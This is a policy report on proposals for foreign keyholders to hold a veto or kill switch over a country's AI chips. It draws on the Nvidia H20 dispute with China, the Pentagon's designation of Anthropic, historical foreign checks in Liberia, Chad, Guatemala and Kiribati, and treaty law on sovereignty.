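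On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks of its H20, a slower chip made for China to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration had lifted a block on H20 sales about two weeks earlier, CTV News reported. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator published no test of an H20, and "mature" is a much stronger claim than CNAS had made. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

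Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then published NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. Reber argued that a kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption device for which the government held spare keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' trust.

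Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and part of it concerns secret controls that users haven't agreed to. A veto in a ratified treaty, with a published design, would be neither secret nor imposed. But publishing the design would remove only the doubt Chinese officials had about the H20, which was whether it had a switch. A host that had accepted a foreign veto would be certain that its chips had one.

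### What Chinese officials and buyers did next

Chinese authorities began by sending companies notices that discouraged them from using Nvidia's H20 chips, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported in August. The guidance was strongest for work related to government or national security. According to a Reuters report in Business Standard, regulators also called in Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to explain their purchases. A source told Reuters that officials worried about a different kind of leak, in which Nvidia might ask buyers for information about their clients and pass it to the American government.

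Reports differed on how much pressure officials applied. Reuters said officials had not ordered companies to stop buying, but Asia Times cited a report in The Information that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend their orders. In September the regulator went further, telling companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel existing orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

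Nvidia's position in China then weakened a great deal. It shipped 678,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. These figures come from the research firm IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). For the whole of 2025, IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards and 812,000 from Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. If IDC counted the same way in both reports, subtraction gives a rough figure for the six months after the summons:

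| Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 1.2 million | 0.3 million |
| July–December 2025 | 1.0 million | 0.5 million |
| January–June 2026 | 0.7 million | 0.6 million |

Nvidia's shipments fell by about a fifth in the half-year after the summons and by about a third in the next. Chinese buyers were therefore leaving Nvidia, but many still bought from it. The figures are limited because IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's share, as 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) pointed out. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reported in July that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, where Chinese chips have made less progress.

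### How much of this was fear of a switch?

The move to Chinese chips began long before the summons. The United States cut Huawei off from advanced chips in 2019 and restricted AI chip sales to all of China in 2022. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, rose by more than 4,000% in the first half of 2025, which ended before the regulator made any accusation about the H20.

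Export controls cannot fully explain what happened next. In July 2025 Washington was reopening the H20 trade and Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing obstructed the purchases. It did the same with the faster H200. ABC News reported that by the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, Beijing had switched to encouraging the use of domestic chips.

This leaves two explanations for the government's behaviour: fear of foreign control and a wish to help Chinese chipmakers. The especially strong advice against using H20s in government and security work fits the first, since a government that only wanted to help Huawei would have had little reason to single out those uses. But officials also demanded that companies explain why they needed H20s when they could buy Chinese chips, according to a Financial Times report cited by Asia Times, which fits the second. The Financial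 Times also reported that Chinese leaders had taken offence when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to its technology.

The buyers themselves seem to have been much less worried about a switch. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that, despite the summons, Tencent originally planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. The company is now considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, because of the American rule of November 2026 against renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. Chinese companies had relied on those data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, although an American order could cut them off there more easily than at home.

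The suspicion probably had a secondary effect, giving the Chinese government a respectable reason to turn down chips that its companies wanted. It may have mattered most in sensitive work. China's case is therefore weak evidence that an unused veto would make a host rebuild, because China was already rebuilding and regarded the United States as a rival, whereas the hosts in most proposals would be dealing with partners. It is better evidence that a government can use talk of a switch to justify a policy it already favours.

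China also shows that a government may want to stop relying on foreign technology and still be unable to. Domestic factories cannot meet demand, and the American rules limit what Chinese designers can order from TSMC and Samsung. AsiaOne reported that Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment is likely to slow, and that Moonshot AI, a developer of large models, had warned that the time between major releases could stretch from six months to more than a year. China has worked on this problem since 2019 with enormous resources, so few other hosts could do better.

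CNAS argued that blanket export bans encourage foreign companies to drop American suppliers, and had hoped that chips able to verify their own location would reduce that pressure by allowing narrower bans. Beijing's reaction suggests that some governments would see such controls as another reason to drop American suppliers. Those governments may soon have more to object to. On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia said the same week that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt software that can track its chips for American audits. That requirement makes the Chinese regulator's claim about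 tracking more plausible than it was in 2025.

### Buses, solar farms and fighter jets

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, tested whether manufacturers could control its electric buses remotely. It took two buses, one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, underground, where outside signals could not reach them. Ruter found that Yutong could access its bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. In theory, Yutong could also use this link to stop the bus. The Dutch bus could not receive updates remotely. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused the link, and kept its Chinese buses, which it could disconnect by removing the SIM card. It planned firewalls to keep control in Norway and stricter security requirements for future purchases.

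In November 2024 Lithuania's parliament passed a law to stop companies from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar farms, wind farms and batteries with a capacity above 100 kilowatts. The rule applied to new installations from May 2025, and existing ones had another year to comply. Owners could keep their Chinese equipment as long as the manufacturer could no longer operate it from abroad. Lithuania acted without waiting for a remote shutdown, probably because the precaution cost less than a blackout would.

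Neither solution would work against an expiring licence, because disconnected chips could not renew it and would stop working. A worried government would therefore lose its easiest response. To escape foreign control, it would have to break the locks, replace the chips, or persuade the keyholders to change the terms.

The F-35 is a closer comparison, because its foreign owners depend on continuing American support. Rumours of a kill switch spread in March 2025, when the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that there was one, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. But the United States controls most of the software updates and spare parts, and helps prepare the files that let the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles. If it withheld this support, a European air force could keep flying for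 a while, but with fewer working aircraft and a growing risk of losing them in combat.

Most European owners knew this and carried on with the F-35. Denmark ordered 16 more in October 2025, even though Trump had spent much of the year demanding Greenland. Belgium decided to buy 11 more. Canada began reviewing its planned purchase of 88 but had already committed to the first 16. Spain, which had not ordered any, ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 and looked to European aircraft instead, partly because it wanted to spend its defence money in Europe. A Dutch defence minister, Gijs Tuinman, suggested in February 2026 that it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. Whether or not he was right, his remark shows that even an official of a loyal ally had considered how to get around American control.

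### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has treated a domestic supplier's influence over AI as a security risk. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from its contracts. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

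In this case the host replaced the supplier, or at least gave itself the legal means to, though nobody had shown that Anthropic had disabled a model during a military operation. The company was also easier to control than any foreign keyholder, since American courts could hear its case and American police could enforce their orders. A government that would not accept limits from a company in San Francisco seems unlikely to accept a shutdown power held in Ottawa or Tokyo, at least for military computers. This is a problem for Forethought's proposal, which was designed with the United States in mind as the host.

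As with the H20, there may have been other motives. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

### When is it worth leaving?

A simple comparison explains much of the difference between these cases. Let *p* be the chance that someone abroad will use the switch in a way the host government does not want, and *H* the harm if they do. Let *C* be the cost of replacing the technology and *R* the cost of any retaliation for doing so. The government tolerates the switch as long as:

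*p* × *H* < *C* + *R*

Suppose *H* is 500, *C* is 50 and *R* is 10. The government stays unless it thinks the chance of unwelcome use is above 12%. If it can isolate the equipment at a cost of 1, with no retaliation, it acts when it thinks the chance is above 0.2%. Lithuania is roughly in this position, while Denmark is closer to the first case. If export controls have already forced a country to pay for most of a replacement industry, the extra cost of leaving might be only 5. A chance above 1% would then be enough, which may be why a weak suspicion mattered in China.

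| Case | What the government or operator did |
|---|---|
| China and Nvidia's H20 | Replaced gradually, with other motives |
| Oslo's Chinese buses | Carried on, prepared to isolate and tightened terms for new buses |
| Lithuania's power equipment | Isolated |
| Denmark's and Belgium's F-35s | Carried on and ordered more |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Moved to replace |

European governments followed the same pattern with American AI services. They reacted angrily to the order of June 2026 but mostly kept using the services.

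For AI chips, *C* would be very large, so most governments would probably tolerate a veto once they had accepted it. They might become less tolerant if AI came to run hospitals, banks and the army, because *H* would grow. A trade dispute, or an election that brought hostile leaders to power in a keyholder's country, could raise *p* quickly.

### The governments most likely to leave

The comparison is very different for a leader who intends to stay in power illegally and so expects the keyholders to use the veto, which exists to stop such leaders. If an honest government puts *p* at 2%, its expected loss is 10, well below the 60 it would cost to leave. A leader planning a self-coup might put *p* at 60%, for an expected loss of 300. That leader may also care less about the cost of new chips, which taxpayers would pay, than about the risk of going to prison if the chips stopped halfway through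 a power grab.

A foreign veto over AI compute creates a selection problem. It would stay in place over governments that don't need restraining, while the governments it was meant for would have the strongest reason to remove it, just as some have expelled foreign investigators whose work threatened them. After a few decades, the keyholders might never have had to refuse a signature, but only because every dangerous government had left the arrangement.

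Leaving early has a serious drawback for a would-be dictator: other people can see it. Suppose 5% of governments are planning a power grab, and 60% of those leave the arrangement, compared with 5% of honest governments. Of every 1,000 governments, 30 planners and about 48 honest governments would leave. A government that left would then have a 39% chance of being a planner, up from 5%. Parliament, journalists and foreign governments would have good reason to ask what it was preparing for, and they would have years to act while it replaced the chips.

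The warning is much weaker if honest governments often leave too. If 30% of them did, the chance that a departing government was planning a power grab would be only about 10%. China shows how easily a government can give respectable reasons for replacing foreign chips, such as jobs, security and national pride, and many honest governments would have the same reasons. A leader could subsidise a domestic chip industry for years with the opposition's support, without anyone needing to mention the veto.

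A leader may not have time for this strategy. If replacing the chips takes eight years, a leader with a four-year term cannot finish before the next election, and one who thinks of a self-coup only after losing an election is too late to start. The foreign state could still use its veto against them unless an earlier government had already begun the work. Breaking the locks would suit an impatient leader better, because it may take less time and is easier to hide. Foreign observers could hardly miss a new chip factory, but they would probably not notice a few hundred chips in a government laboratory.

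## How long have other checks held by foreigners survived?

Governments have sometimes given foreigners the power to block or challenge their decisions, usually because they needed money or skills from abroad. Foreign co-signers controlled spending in parts of Liberia's government for more than three years, until Liberians took over the job as planned. About two years after its oil money began to arrive, Chad rewrote the rules it had agreed with the World Bank. A UN-backed commission investigated corruption in Guatemala for 12 years, until a president it was investigating refused to renew it. Kiribati's president suspended three foreign judges a week after they ruled against the government. None of these checks relied on a technical lock, so these cases are better evidence about why governments turn against a foreign check than about whether they could break such a lock.

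### Co-signers in Liberia

Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, and donors soon became alarmed at corruption under the transitional government. In September 2005 that government accepted the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Programme (GEMAP), which placed foreign financial controllers inside state bodies. According to UNMIL, the UN mission in Liberia, the government agreed only after realising that donors really might stop all aid.

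The controllers worked in the state enterprises that ran the ports, the main airport, petroleum storage and the forests. They had to approve every payment voucher, and a foreign adviser in the budget office had similar power. *Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* (Cohen, Mohan and colleagues, 2010) assessed the programme for the American aid agency that paid for most of it. It reports that the controllers refused to sign for payments that were outside the budget or broke the purchasing rules. The controllers also cut petty cash and moved salaries from cash to bank accounts, which reduced the number of "ghost workers", employees who existed only on the payroll.

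The enterprises' managers fought back, and sometimes a controller lost the job. More often, President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who took office in January 2006, supported the controllers, and the manager had to move. Many of the people whom Cohen and colleagues interviewed thought her public support was central to the programme's success, although political reasons sometimes made her reluctant to intervene. One controller left early after an apparent conflict of interest over the purchase of accounting software.

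In September and October 2009 the controllers handed their signing power to Liberians. Six months later, Cohen and colleagues found no significant backsliding, though this was a short time and they relied partly on a review by the programme's own contractor. Liberia seems to have lost nothing by ending the arrangement. In 2010 it qualified for debt relief that would cut its foreign debt from $4.1 billion to about $135 million. The Addis Tax Initiative's *Governance and Economic Management Support (GEMS)* describes a five-year, $45 million successor programme that the United States paid for and that did not centre on foreign co-signers.

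The prospect of debt relief gave Liberia a strong reason to keep the controllers, but the president also wanted them, because they restrained managers she had her own reasons to restrain. Nobody found out whether they could have stopped a payment she badly wanted to make.

### Chad's oil account

In the late 1990s a group of oil companies led by ExxonMobil wanted to pipe oil more than 1,000 kilometres from southern Chad to the coast of Cameroon. The companies and their banks would go ahead only with a development bank as a partner. So the World Bank could set conditions, even though it and its affiliates supplied about 9% of the planned cost, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009).

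Chad, then one of the poorest countries in the world, passed a law in 1999 that set aside 10% of its direct oil revenue for future generations and most of the rest for purposes such as health, education and roads. The companies paid the money into an account in London, and the Bank could block Chad's withdrawals. A committee in Chad, with four of its nine seats reserved for civil society, reviewed spending proposals but could not enforce its decisions.

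The oil began to flow in late 2003. On 29 December 2005 Chad amended the law. It abolished the fund for future generations, used the fund's $36 million to cover the budget deficit, and added security to the list of priorities. On 6 January 2006 the Bank froze the London account and suspended about $124 million of aid, as the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006) reported. The Bank then accepted the abolition of the fund, and in July Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on the priority sectors, this time excluding security. In 2007 it spent about 58% on them, mainly because military spending had risen sharply.

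Chad's parliament had no power over the London account, which should have made it the strongest part of the arrangement. But the oil companies stopped paying into it for a time at the government's request, after getting a waiver from the lenders. According to unconfirmed reports, the government had threatened to nationalise the companies' operations. One person told the World Bank's evaluators that the safeguard on the revenue had turned out to be flimsy.

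By then Chad needed the Bank much less. High oil prices brought Chad almost $4.4 billion between 2003 and 2008, 17 times the forecast. The $124 million that the Bank suspended equaled about 41% of Chad's oil revenue in 2005, but would have been only 7% in 2008. President Idriss Déby also had more urgent uses for the money. He had removed presidential term limits in 2005, and rebels attacked the capital in 2006 and 2008.

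The Bank made the final break by asking Chad to repay its loans for the oil programme early. In September 2008 Chad paid $65.7 million, roughly two weeks of oil revenue. Critics quoted in GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters* said the Bank had never had any means of enforcing the agreement. The evaluators thought that Chad had probably spent more on the priority sectors than it would have without the Bank, but found that the rule of law and control of corruption had deteriorated sharply.

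### Guatemala's commission

The 1996 accords that ended Guatemala's civil war committed the government to fight clandestine groups linked to the state. Al Jazeera's *Guatemala's anti-corruption CICIG body to shut down* (2019) reports that a court ruling stopped a first agreement with the UN in 2004. New negotiations led to the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) in 2007. Congress approved it that August, months after Guatemalan police officers were arrested over the murder of three visiting Salvadoran politicians.

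CICIG investigated alongside the national prosecutors and had no veto. It depended on the state it was investigating for office space, security and trustworthy colleagues, according to a report by IBI Consultants. Even so, it became a serious threat to people in power. In April 2015 police arrested several senior officials over a customs fraud known as La Línea. A week later President Otto Pérez Molina, under American pressure, agreed to extend the commission's mandate. He resigned that September as the same investigation reached him. By 2019 the commission had helped bring 120 cases against 1,540 people, according to iNFOnews's summary of its final report.

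The next elected president, Jimmy Morales, turned against CICIG when it began investigating his family and then the financing of his campaign. In August 2017 he ordered its head, Iván Velásquez, to leave the country, but the Constitutional Court blocked the order. A year later he announced that he would not renew the mandate and barred Velásquez from returning. When he tried to end the agreement immediately in January 2019, the court stopped him again. The commission stayed until its mandate expired on 3 September 2019.

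LatinNews' *Guatemala’s Cicig shuts its doors* (2019) attributes the closure to the commission's call for an investigation of Morales, the loss of American support and a hostile legislature, many of whose members could have faced investigation themselves. Latin America Reports' *Farewell to Guatemala’s anti-corruption commission* (2019) cites a poll in which 72% of citizens viewed the commission favourably, but the incoming president, Alejandro Giammattei, also refused to renew it.

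Morales seems to have suffered few consequences for closing CICIG, because Washington was no longer defending it. The closure mainly hurt Guatemala's justice system. Human Rights Watch's *Guatemala* warned that it put more than 60 ongoing corruption cases at risk. In 2021 the head of the prosecutors' office that had worked most closely with the commission fled the country after the attorney general dismissed him.

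### Kiribati's foreign judges

Kiribati, a Pacific country of about 130,000 people, has few senior lawyers, and by 2018 all but one of its past High Court judges had come from abroad. That year it appointed David Lambourne to the court, an Australian who had lived in Kiribati since 1995. He was visiting Australia when the pandemic closed the border in 2020, and the government never gave him a place on its repatriation flights. It also withheld his pay until he signed a contract limiting him to a three-year term. By then his wife, Tessie Lambourne, led the opposition.

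In November 2021 the chief justice, a New Zealander named William Hastings, ruled that Lambourne's appointment had no fixed end. In May 2022 President Taneti Maamau suspended Lambourne over a complaint of misconduct. The following month Maamau suspended Hastings too, a day before Hastings was due to hear Lambourne's challenge.

On 11 August immigration officers and police took Lambourne to the airport to deport him. The Court of Appeal of Kiribati's *Attorney-General v Lambourne* (2022) reports that the officials still tried to put him on the plane after the court ordered a halt, and failed only because the airline read the order and refused to carry him. The three appeal judges, all retired from senior courts in New Zealand, quashed the deportation on 26 August. They called the claim that Lambourne was a security risk "far-fetched". On 2 September Maamau suspended all three, which left the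 country with no judge above the level of magistrate, according to RNZ's *Kiribati Government hits out again at judiciary* (2022).

The government's lawyer had accused the judges of a "judicial coup" that gave a colleague a job for life. A minister later denied that politics had anything to do with Lambourne's removal, which parliament approved in April 2024. In *Lambourne v Mamau* (2025), a new bench of the Court of Appeal of Kiribati partly supported the government. It found one allegation against Lambourne, that he had delayed a judgment because of his links to the opposition, serious enough to justify an inquiry. But it also ruled that the government had wrongly withheld his salary, and sent his challenge to the inquiry's report back to the High Court.

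The dispute harmed Kiribati mainly through its own courts, which had built up huge backlogs by April 2024, according to Cook Islands News' *Kiribati MPs vote to remove High Court Judge from office* (2024). The new appeal bench again included judges from elsewhere in the Pacific, so the government had replaced the judges who had ruled against it but kept the institution.

### Money, survival and allies at home

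| Case | What the foreigners could do | How the check ended | Main cost to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | Refuse to co-sign payments | Planned handover after more than three years | None apparent |
| Chad | Withhold aid and freeze an oil account | Chad changed the law after two years, and the Bank left in 2008 | Suspended aid, early repayment of $65.7 million |
| Guatemala | Investigate officials with local prosecutors | The president let the mandate expire after 12 years | Corruption cases at risk |
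| Kiribati | Declare government acts unlawful | The president suspended the judges a week after their ruling | A period without senior courts, then backlogs |

Judging from the table, a foreign check seems to last while the host needs money or recognition, and to fail once it threatens the leader. Chad fits this pattern well, but its oil wealth and its rebels arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to know which mattered more. In Guatemala, Pérez Molina extended the commission's mandate while it was closing in on his government. Morales faced a similar threat three years later and refused. The United States had pressed for renewal in 2015 but did not defend the commission in 2018.

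In Kiribati, President Maamau reacted harshly to the judges' ruling even though it protected his main rival's husband and did not immediately endanger his own position. A government may therefore try to remove foreign keyholders over a refusal much less important than blocking a self-coup.

Allies at home helped, but not reliably. Guatemala's Constitutional Court kept the commission in the country for almost eight months after Morales tried to expel it, but neither the court nor the commission's popularity could make him sign a renewal. In Kiribati the opposition took the judges' side and tabled a motion of no confidence. But Lambourne's connection to the opposition was also part of the complaint against him, so such an ally can make a foreign check look partisan. The most effective ally in the four cases was Liberia's president, but a veto meant to stop a self-coup could not count on the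 president's help.

Four cases cannot establish how often foreign checks fail. This report includes them because they resemble a foreign veto and their endings are well documented, and it has no control group of similar arrangements that nobody challenged. Checks that quietly survive are easy to overlook. For example, several independent Caribbean countries still send their final appeals to the Privy Council in London, which some scholars would describe as shared sovereignty. All four hosts were also far poorer and weaker than the United States, the host in Forethought's proposal.

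### What would a lock have changed?

A lock would have helped least in Guatemala, because an investigation needs witnesses, prosecutors and courts as well as permission. CICIG's mandate ended unless the Guatemalan government agreed to extend it, so Morales only had to wait. If foreign keyholders had to renew an AI licence, waiting would instead hurt the host. Barring Velásquez from Guatemala also made his work much harder, whereas a keyholder could refuse to sign from anywhere.

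In Kiribati the judges depended on officials to carry out their orders, and the officials ignored those orders. Lambourne stayed in August 2022 because the plane belonged to a company that Maamau did not control. Locked chips would similarly prevent local police from deciding the outcome. Suspending the keyholders would not help the government, since it would still lack their signatures. This would change if the treaty also let the president appoint temporary replacements whose signatures the chips accepted.

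Liberia's controllers already worked much like keyholders, but their power depended on rules and on the president's support. A determined president could have told the enterprises and their banks to accept one signature instead of two. Cryptographic keys would have prevented this, but they would not have made the controllers any better informed. Cohen and colleagues note that a ministry's voucher could have all the right documents and signatures and still be fraudulent.

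The difference might have been greatest in Chad. If every payment of oil money had needed the Bank's signature, which parliament could not supply by changing the law, the amendment of December 2005 would not have released any money. The government could still have bought weapons with other funds. In 2000 it had spent much of a $25 million bonus from the oil companies on military equipment, which it could do because the agreement with the Bank did not cover the bonus.

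The evaluators' figures imply that about 55% of Chad's government revenue came from outside the oil sector in 2005, but only 19% in 2008. As oil revenue grew, the Bank's threat to withhold aid became weaker, but a working lock on the oil money would have become stronger, because other funds could have replaced less of it. A lock on AI chips could likewise gain force as a government came to rely on them. But the government would also have more reason to break the lock or leave the arrangement early, and leaders planning a power grab are the most likely to do so.

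Even a perfect lock on the London account would have failed once the oil companies stopped paying into it. A host government could put the same kind of pressure on chip companies, which would have staff, customers and property in the country to protect, to deliver machines without locks. Foreign keyholders would therefore need leverage over the suppliers as well as control over the chips already in place.

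## Does a foreign veto violate the host state's sovereignty?

A foreign veto would not violate international law if the host state had accepted it by treaty, because states may limit their own freedom. The legal case for the veto is weaker if it comes built into imported chips without such an agreement, and weakest if it was hidden in them. Even a lawful veto may be undemocratic, because it could let people whom voters cannot remove shut down an elected government's computers. A veto used against the secret police could also disable hospitals and the army, which may depend on the same chips.

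### What the rule against intervention forbids

Under the United Nations Charter, all member states are equal in sovereignty, and none may threaten or use force against another's territory or political independence. The Charter also bars the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The rule that states may not intervene in each other's affairs, even without force, comes mainly from customary law, which forms when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it.

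The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States for mining its ports and supporting the rebels known as the contras. The judges held that intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion over something a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Arming and training the contras clearly met this test. The United States had also ended its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90% and imposed a trade embargo, but the judges did not consider these economic measures a breach of the rule. A state may stop trading with another unless a treaty or other legal duty prevents it. The United States and Nicaragua had a commercial treaty, and the judges found that the embargo violated it.

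Refusing to sign a licence resembles an embargo, because the keyholders withhold something and use no force. But an embargo leaves the target with the goods it has already bought, whereas a refusal would disable machines that the host owns, on its own territory. If the keyholders demanded a change of leader in return for their signatures, they would be pressuring the host over the kind of choice that the judges said must remain free. It is therefore uncertain whether such a refusal would be legal without the host's consent.

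A self-coup would not give foreigners a general right to intervene. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua's government of moving towards a "totalitarian Communist dictatorship", but the International Court of Justice held that a state's choice of political system does not justify intervention. The UN Security Council can order states to interrupt economic relations and communications with a country if it finds a threat to peace. But any of its five permanent members can block such an order, including the United States, the host in Forethought's proposal.

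### The right to accept a limit

On 21 March 1921, the British steamship *Wimbledon* arrived at Germany's Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for a Polish naval base. Germany refused to let it through, citing its neutrality in the war between Poland and Russia. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships from every country at peace with it. Germany argued that it could not have signed away its rights as a neutral state in advance, because they were an essential part of its sovereignty.

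In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected Germany's sovereignty argument. It held that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but that the power to make such commitments is "an attribute of State sovereignty". The International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment applied the same principle to a subject closer to a self-coup, finding that a state may make a binding promise to other states to hold free elections.

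Nicaragua's promise to hold elections was political rather than legally binding. The judges added that Nicaragua had also made the promise to the Organization of American States, so the United States alone could not have insisted on it. If a host promised to respect its constitution as part of an AI veto, it would therefore need to make that promise by treaty, directly to the keyholders' countries or to an organisation that held the keys.

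The wording of the veto clause would matter too. The Permanent Court of International Justice said that judges should read an unclear limit on sovereignty narrowly, but not so narrowly that they defeat its plain meaning. The German judge in the case, Schücking (1923), wrote that rights over another state's territory should limit its sovereignty as little as possible. A clause that let keyholders stop signing after a cancelled election would be harder to evade than one that referred to "a serious threat to democracy", which would invite argument over what counted.

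Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles under duress, since the Allies had threatened to resume the war if it refused. Under modern law, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat of force, but economic pressure does not make a treaty void. If a supplier's government insisted on a veto in exchange for access to advanced chips, the treaty would probably still be valid, although a poor country would have little real choice.

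The judgment did not secure access to the canal for long. In November 1936 Germany renounced the Versailles rules on its waterways. Because the canal ran through German territory, Germany could take back control without anyone's permission.

### Treaty, contract, disclosed lock, hidden lock

If a treaty set out the reasons for which the keyholders could refuse to sign, the host could not complain of coercion when they refused for one of those reasons. If they refused to sign to win a trade dispute, they would break the treaty and might also be intervening unlawfully.

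Under a contract, a ministry or data-centre company would agree that its chips need regular licences from a foreign supplier. The rule against intervention applies to states, so a private supplier would not break it by refusing to renew the licences, but the supplier's home government might break it by ordering the refusal. The host's parliament could pass a law overriding the contract, and a local court could order the supplier to keep signing licences, but neither step would restart the chips if the signing keys were abroad. Contracts also get much less public scrutiny than treaties, so a few companies could accept foreign control over most of a country's computing power without a vote in parliament.

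If the manufacturer built the lock into its chips and disclosed it, the state's consent is harder to establish. The buyer knew about the lock and the government allowed the import, but neither clearly agreed to foreign control over the state's politics. Selling the chips is probably lawful, because a country that may refuse to sell them can usually attach conditions, but using the lock against a government is less likely to be lawful.

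States disagree about whether remote interference with computers violates sovereignty. Britain has argued that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids interference that falls short of unlawful intervention, while France says that a cyberattack with effects on French territory can violate French sovereignty. In July 2025, governments agreed to use a new permanent UN forum to continue discussing how international law applies in cyberspace, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

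The host state would not have consented to a hidden lock. Under a UN norm quoted in Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm I*, states should prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions" in technology so that users can trust what they buy. Governments repeated their concern about such functions in the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), but the report describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding. Whoever hid the lock might also say that it was protective rather than harmful.

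The coercion test does not fit a hidden lock well. A lock cannot put pressure on a government that doesn't know about it, so coercion would begin only when someone used the lock or threatened to. For the same reason, a hidden lock could not deter a leader from attempting a self-coup, so secrecy would remove one of the veto's main benefits. It would also make the veto harder to defend in law.

### When the treaty ends but the lock remains

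A state can leave a treaty if the treaty allows it or all the other parties agree. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, a state normally has no right to leave, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In either of those cases, the state must give at least 12 months' notice.

A serious breach by another party can also release a state from a treaty, but often only in part. Suppose a host has a treaty with five countries that hold keys, and one of them orders its keyholder to refuse signatures during a trade dispute. If the breach specially affects the host, it can suspend the treaty between itself and that country, but it is not automatically released from its obligations to the other four.

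When a state leaves an ordinary treaty, it regains its freedom on the day the withdrawal takes effect. A host state that left a treaty giving foreign keyholders a veto over its AI chips would still need their signatures to run the chips. Withdrawal would end the host's legal duty to respect the veto, but it would also end the keyholders' duty to sign licences, so the chips would stop.

Existing law does not clearly settle who would be right. The host could argue that it had withdrawn its consent and that foreigners were now disabling its property. The keyholders could reply that they were merely ending a service and that the host had known about the lock when it bought the chips. A well-drafted treaty would settle this in advance by requiring the keyholders to release the chips.

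Whether the keyholders could give up control after the host withdraws depends on the hardware. Under the design by Aarne and Petrie, they could sign a final update that removed their own keys. Petrie's embedded off-switches have permanent keys, so the host would still need new licences unless the keyholders handed over their secret keys, which would be unsafe if the same keys controlled chips in other countries.

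Releasing the chips creates another danger, because a leader could withdraw lawfully and carry out the self-coup afterwards. With a 12-month notice period, a president who gave notice on the first day of a four-year term would have unlocked chips for the last three years. A five-year notice period would give voters a chance to replace the president before the chips were unlocked, and many of the chips would be obsolete by then. But five years is a long time to make a country keep an arrangement that its parliament has voted to end.

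### Stopped by people whom voters cannot remove

Supporters of a foreign veto can answer the democratic objection by appealing to precommitment, which means limiting your own future choices for a good reason. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the philosopher Jon Elster, discusses how Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Similarly, a parliament that fears what a later government might do could accept a foreign veto while the current government still respects the constitution.

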